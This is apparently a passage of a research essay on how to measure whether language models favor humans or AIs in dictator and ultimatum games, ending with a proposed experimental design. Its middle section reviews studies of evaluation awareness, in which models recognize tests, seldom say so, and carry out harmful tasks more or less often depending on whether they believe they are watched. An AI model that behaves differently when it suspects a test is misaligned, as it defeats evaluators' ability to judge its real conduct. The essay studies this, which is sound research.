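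Doubt about the labels can make a model's preference look weaker than it is. If a model believes either label with probability p, and treats both counterparts alike when it doesn't, the measured label effect will on average be p times the effect under full belief. At p = 0.5, a model that would give humans 20 points more under full belief would give them only 10 more.

The model may also doubt one label more than the other. A scripted request with a fixed answer format might look like it came from software, which would make "human" harder to believe than "AI". Wang and colleagues found that doubt about whether outsiders were human brought back bias against them. If the model concludes that nobody will receive the money, a generous answer gives up nothing and helps no one, so it reveals little about the model's regard for its counterpart.

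### Whether the model treats the game as a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. Its main score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each of the three commercial developers' newest model scored higher than its older ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger open models also detect tests better.

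One question Li and colleagues used was whether a subtly incorrect answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world. Such an answer is plainly unlikely to harm anyone when the prompt is about dividing an imaginary $10.

Part of this ability is recognizing a format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) controlled for format and found that the best open model scored only 0.622. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* similarly finds that signals inside models respond mostly to the structured layout of benchmarks. Economic games usually have numbered rules and a fixed answer template, so models may still recognize them as tests.

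*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model that can identify a test when asked may not have noticed it while answering. Models rarely mention a test explicitly in their written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so less than 5% of the time in every condition. In a donation task from *Value Leakage* (2026), which is closer to a dictator game, Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning showed clear awareness of a test in 5.1% of cases and weak signs, such as calling the prompt a manipulation attempt, in another 53%.

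Such rates depend heavily on how researchers score the text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had another model rate replies from six open models on a scale from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. When they rescored the replies on a scale from 0 to 100, the share scoring above 0 rose from about 3–6% to 57–67% for the instruction-trained versions of two of these models.

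Heidari and colleagues also found that the internal activity of all six models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, but this difference barely predicted which replies would mention a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into text. They found signs of test recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Their method sometimes produces false details, and it flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, so the rates are uncertain. Still, a rationale that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model took the game as real.

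Recognizing a test can change what a model does, but the direction varies by model. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers pushed models' internal activity toward or away from test awareness. In scenarios presented as real, QwQ carried out harmful tasks more often when pushed toward awareness (56.3%, up from 36.2%), while Qwen3 did so more often when pushed away from it (41.8%, up from 20.1%). Both models also complied much more often in hypothetical scenarios, which is a concern for games played with imaginary money. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a result like Qwen3's, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake content.

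Heidari and colleagues call the overall evidence on behavior mixed. They also cite an experiment in which training models on documents about how evaluations are designed made the models score as safer, even though the models never mentioned being tested. Papers about economic games also describe how evaluations are designed, and models' training data probably includes many of them.

These experiments concern safety tests, and none measured the effect of labeling a counterpart human or AI. Recognizing a test would matter here only if it changed the gap between how a model treats the two labels. A model that treats the game as a possible test of fairness might split evenly with everyone, which would hide a preference, while one that treats it as a possible test of its attitude to humans might give them more than it otherwise would.

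### Whether the model answers as itself

A model may choose differently when it plays a persona or advises a user than when it plays for itself. Even without these roles, a chat model still has a character, because it learns during training to act as a helpful assistant, and a company can modify this character through the system prompt. Asking which role the model will have in practice may be more useful than asking which one is its true self. If a company uses a model to negotiate for customers, results from the advising role are more relevant than results from a model dividing its own $10. But a disposition should appear in several roles, so a label effect found only in the advising role should be attributed to that role.

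### From the game to other behavior

Even for people, choices in economic games are a poor guide to behavior elsewhere. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) found that these choices poorly explained both people's social behavior in the field and the past behavior they reported.

One possible reason is that a single choice is a noisy measure. The correlation between two measures is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so two measures of the same trait with reliabilities of 0.5 would correlate at only 0.5. A model's answers can look far more reliable than that because it often repeats the same number, but this consistency holds only within one wording of the question.

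Context also affects choices. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) discusses six dictator games that differed only in the verb used for the available actions. The frequency of altruistic choices by people ranged from 5% with "boost" to 29% with "steal". Moving from a game to a workplace changes much more than a verb, so it could easily have a larger effect.

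Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, gave 24 models 17 hypothetical dilemmas, each with a selfish and an altruistic option, and separately asked them to rate their own altruism. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, but their self-ratings averaged 77.5% of the maximum. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap (89% self-rating, 56% altruistic choices), while GPT-4o's figures nearly matched (73% and 71%).

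Andric describes the models as overconfident, but the two percentages are hard to compare. The 77.5% is an average of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, converted to a percentage, not a prediction of how often the model would choose altruistically. Some of the "selfish" options were also sensible, such as waiting for help instead of swimming out to a drowning stranger. The prompts asked the models to advise a friend, so the choices may not show what the models would do themselves.

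Correlating models' descriptions of their own generosity with their choices avoids the problem of comparing the two scales. The correlation was 0.36, but with only 24 models it could not be distinguished from zero, so these descriptions might predict choices moderately well or not at all. Chen also found that after changing groups, three models usually still said they preferred their old group but gave more points to strangers from the new one. Asking a model whether it favors humans therefore cannot replace observing its choices.

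In a post about auditing models, Anthropic says that how much a transcript reveals about risk in deployment depends on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise there and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit. Few models will ever be asked to divide $10 with a stranger, but many will decide whose request to handle first or how much to concede in a negotiation. These decisions involve duties and instructions that the games leave out.

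### What an even split shows

A result with no label effect is also hard to interpret. A model that gives half to its counterpart under either label may regard humans and AIs equally, or it may be following a norm that has little to do with either.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* describes a theory in which dictators give because departing from an equal split has a psychological cost. This cost depends on how strongly the player follows rules and how far the split is from equal. For illustration, suppose a dictator who gives away a share g of the money chooses it to maximize

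(1 − g) − k(1/2 − g)²

The first part is the share the dictator keeps, and k sets the size of the penalty for breaking the norm. For k of at least 1, the best gift is 1/2 − 1/(2k). A dictator with a k of 5 gives 40%, and one with a k of 50 gives 49%, even though the recipient's payoff is not in the formula. If a dictator with a k of 5 for humans applied the norm less strictly to AIs, with a k of 2, it would give AIs 25%. Its label effect would be +15 points, even though it gives no weight to what humans receive.

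An even split can also hide differences that appear in another format. Andric first gave models dilemmas with selfish, altruistic and balanced options, and every model chose the balanced option every time. When Andric removed that option, the share of altruistic choices ranged from 48% to 85%. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra usually split evenly but readily copied favoritism in Chen's experiment. Developers may also have trained models to split evenly in familiar fairness tests, and that training might not extend to less familiar tasks.

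Researchers can check whether the model responds to anything about the recipient. If it gives more to a poor recipient than to a rich one, but gives the same to humans and AIs whose needs match, that is good evidence that it treats them equally. If it gives half in every case, the game is too insensitive to show a preference.

### A design that would separate the four views

A stronger experiment would describe the counterpart as a human participant, an AI participant or just a participant, in both the dictator and the ultimatum game. The unspecified version provides a baseline. If a model gives 40% to humans, 40% to unspecified participants and 25% to AIs, the gap comes from giving less to AIs, not more to humans.

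Each game would have a costly and a costless version. In the costly version, the model keeps whatever it doesn't give. In the costless version, the rest goes to a third participant whom the prompt doesn't identify as human or AI. The counterpart can refuse an offer in either version of the ultimatum game, leaving everyone with nothing.

Three descriptions, two games and two costs make 12 conditions. With 20 wordings of each and 20 repetitions, a model would give 4,800 replies. If the label effect varied across wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, 20 wordings would be enough to estimate its average to within about 5 points. Some wordings should read like ordinary messages instead of numbered rules, because models recognize tests partly by their format.

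To match needs, the prompt could say that each recipient is working on the same job for the same client and needs the same number of points to finish it. The researchers should also run a version without this information, since Chen's results suggest that adding it may itself weaken the label's effect. A third version, in which one recipient needs more than the other, would show whether the model responds to need at all.

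In separate conversations, the researchers would ask the model how likely each counterpart is to accept each offer, how useful the points would be to the counterpart, whether the counterpart exists, and whether the exchange is a test. With open models, they could also look for signs of test recognition in the model's internal activity during each choice.

The last part would be a realistic task, such as the long assignment with a fixed token budget proposed earlier. A human or AI colleague would ask for some of the tokens in an ordinary work message and would have no way to return the favor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and signs that the model recognized a test fell or stayed the same in all of them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of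 the scenario. There should therefore be a clear reason why the colleague needs the tokens and why this agent can spare them.

The table gives the label effect that each view predicts, where positive means more for the human.

| Test | Models favor AIs | Models favor humans | Models respond to expected behavior | The wording produces the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, costly | Negative if the preference is strong enough | Positive if the preference is strong enough | About zero | Sign varies with wording |
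| Dictator game, costless | Negative, probably larger | Positive, probably larger | About zero | Sign varies, perhaps with larger swings |
| Ultimatum game, costly | More negative than forecasts of rejection predict | More positive than forecasts of rejection predict | Matches forecasts of rejection | Sign varies, whatever the forecasts |
| Ultimatum game, costless | Negative | Positive | About zero | Sign varies |
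| Dictator game with matched needs | Still negative | Still positive | About zero | Sign varies |
| Realistic task | Negative | Positive | About zero, as the colleague cannot repay | Unrelated to the results of the games |

The costless ultimatum game is a useful test of the expectations view. The proposer keeps nothing whether or not the counterpart accepts, so a selfish proposer has no reason to offer humans more, whatever it expects them to do. If the label still affected offers, that would suggest that the model cares about one of the recipients or follows a norm about them.

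If a label effect disappeared when the counterparts' needs were equal, the result would not fit any of the four views well. It would suggest that the model gives according to need and uses the label to guess who needs more.

More than one view could be partly right. Expectations might explain most of a model's label effect in the ultimatum game, while a smaller positive effect remained in the costly dictator game. If the model also gave human colleagues more tokens than AI colleagues in the realistic task, that would be evidence of a disposition. If it treated them alike, the remaining effect might be specific to games.
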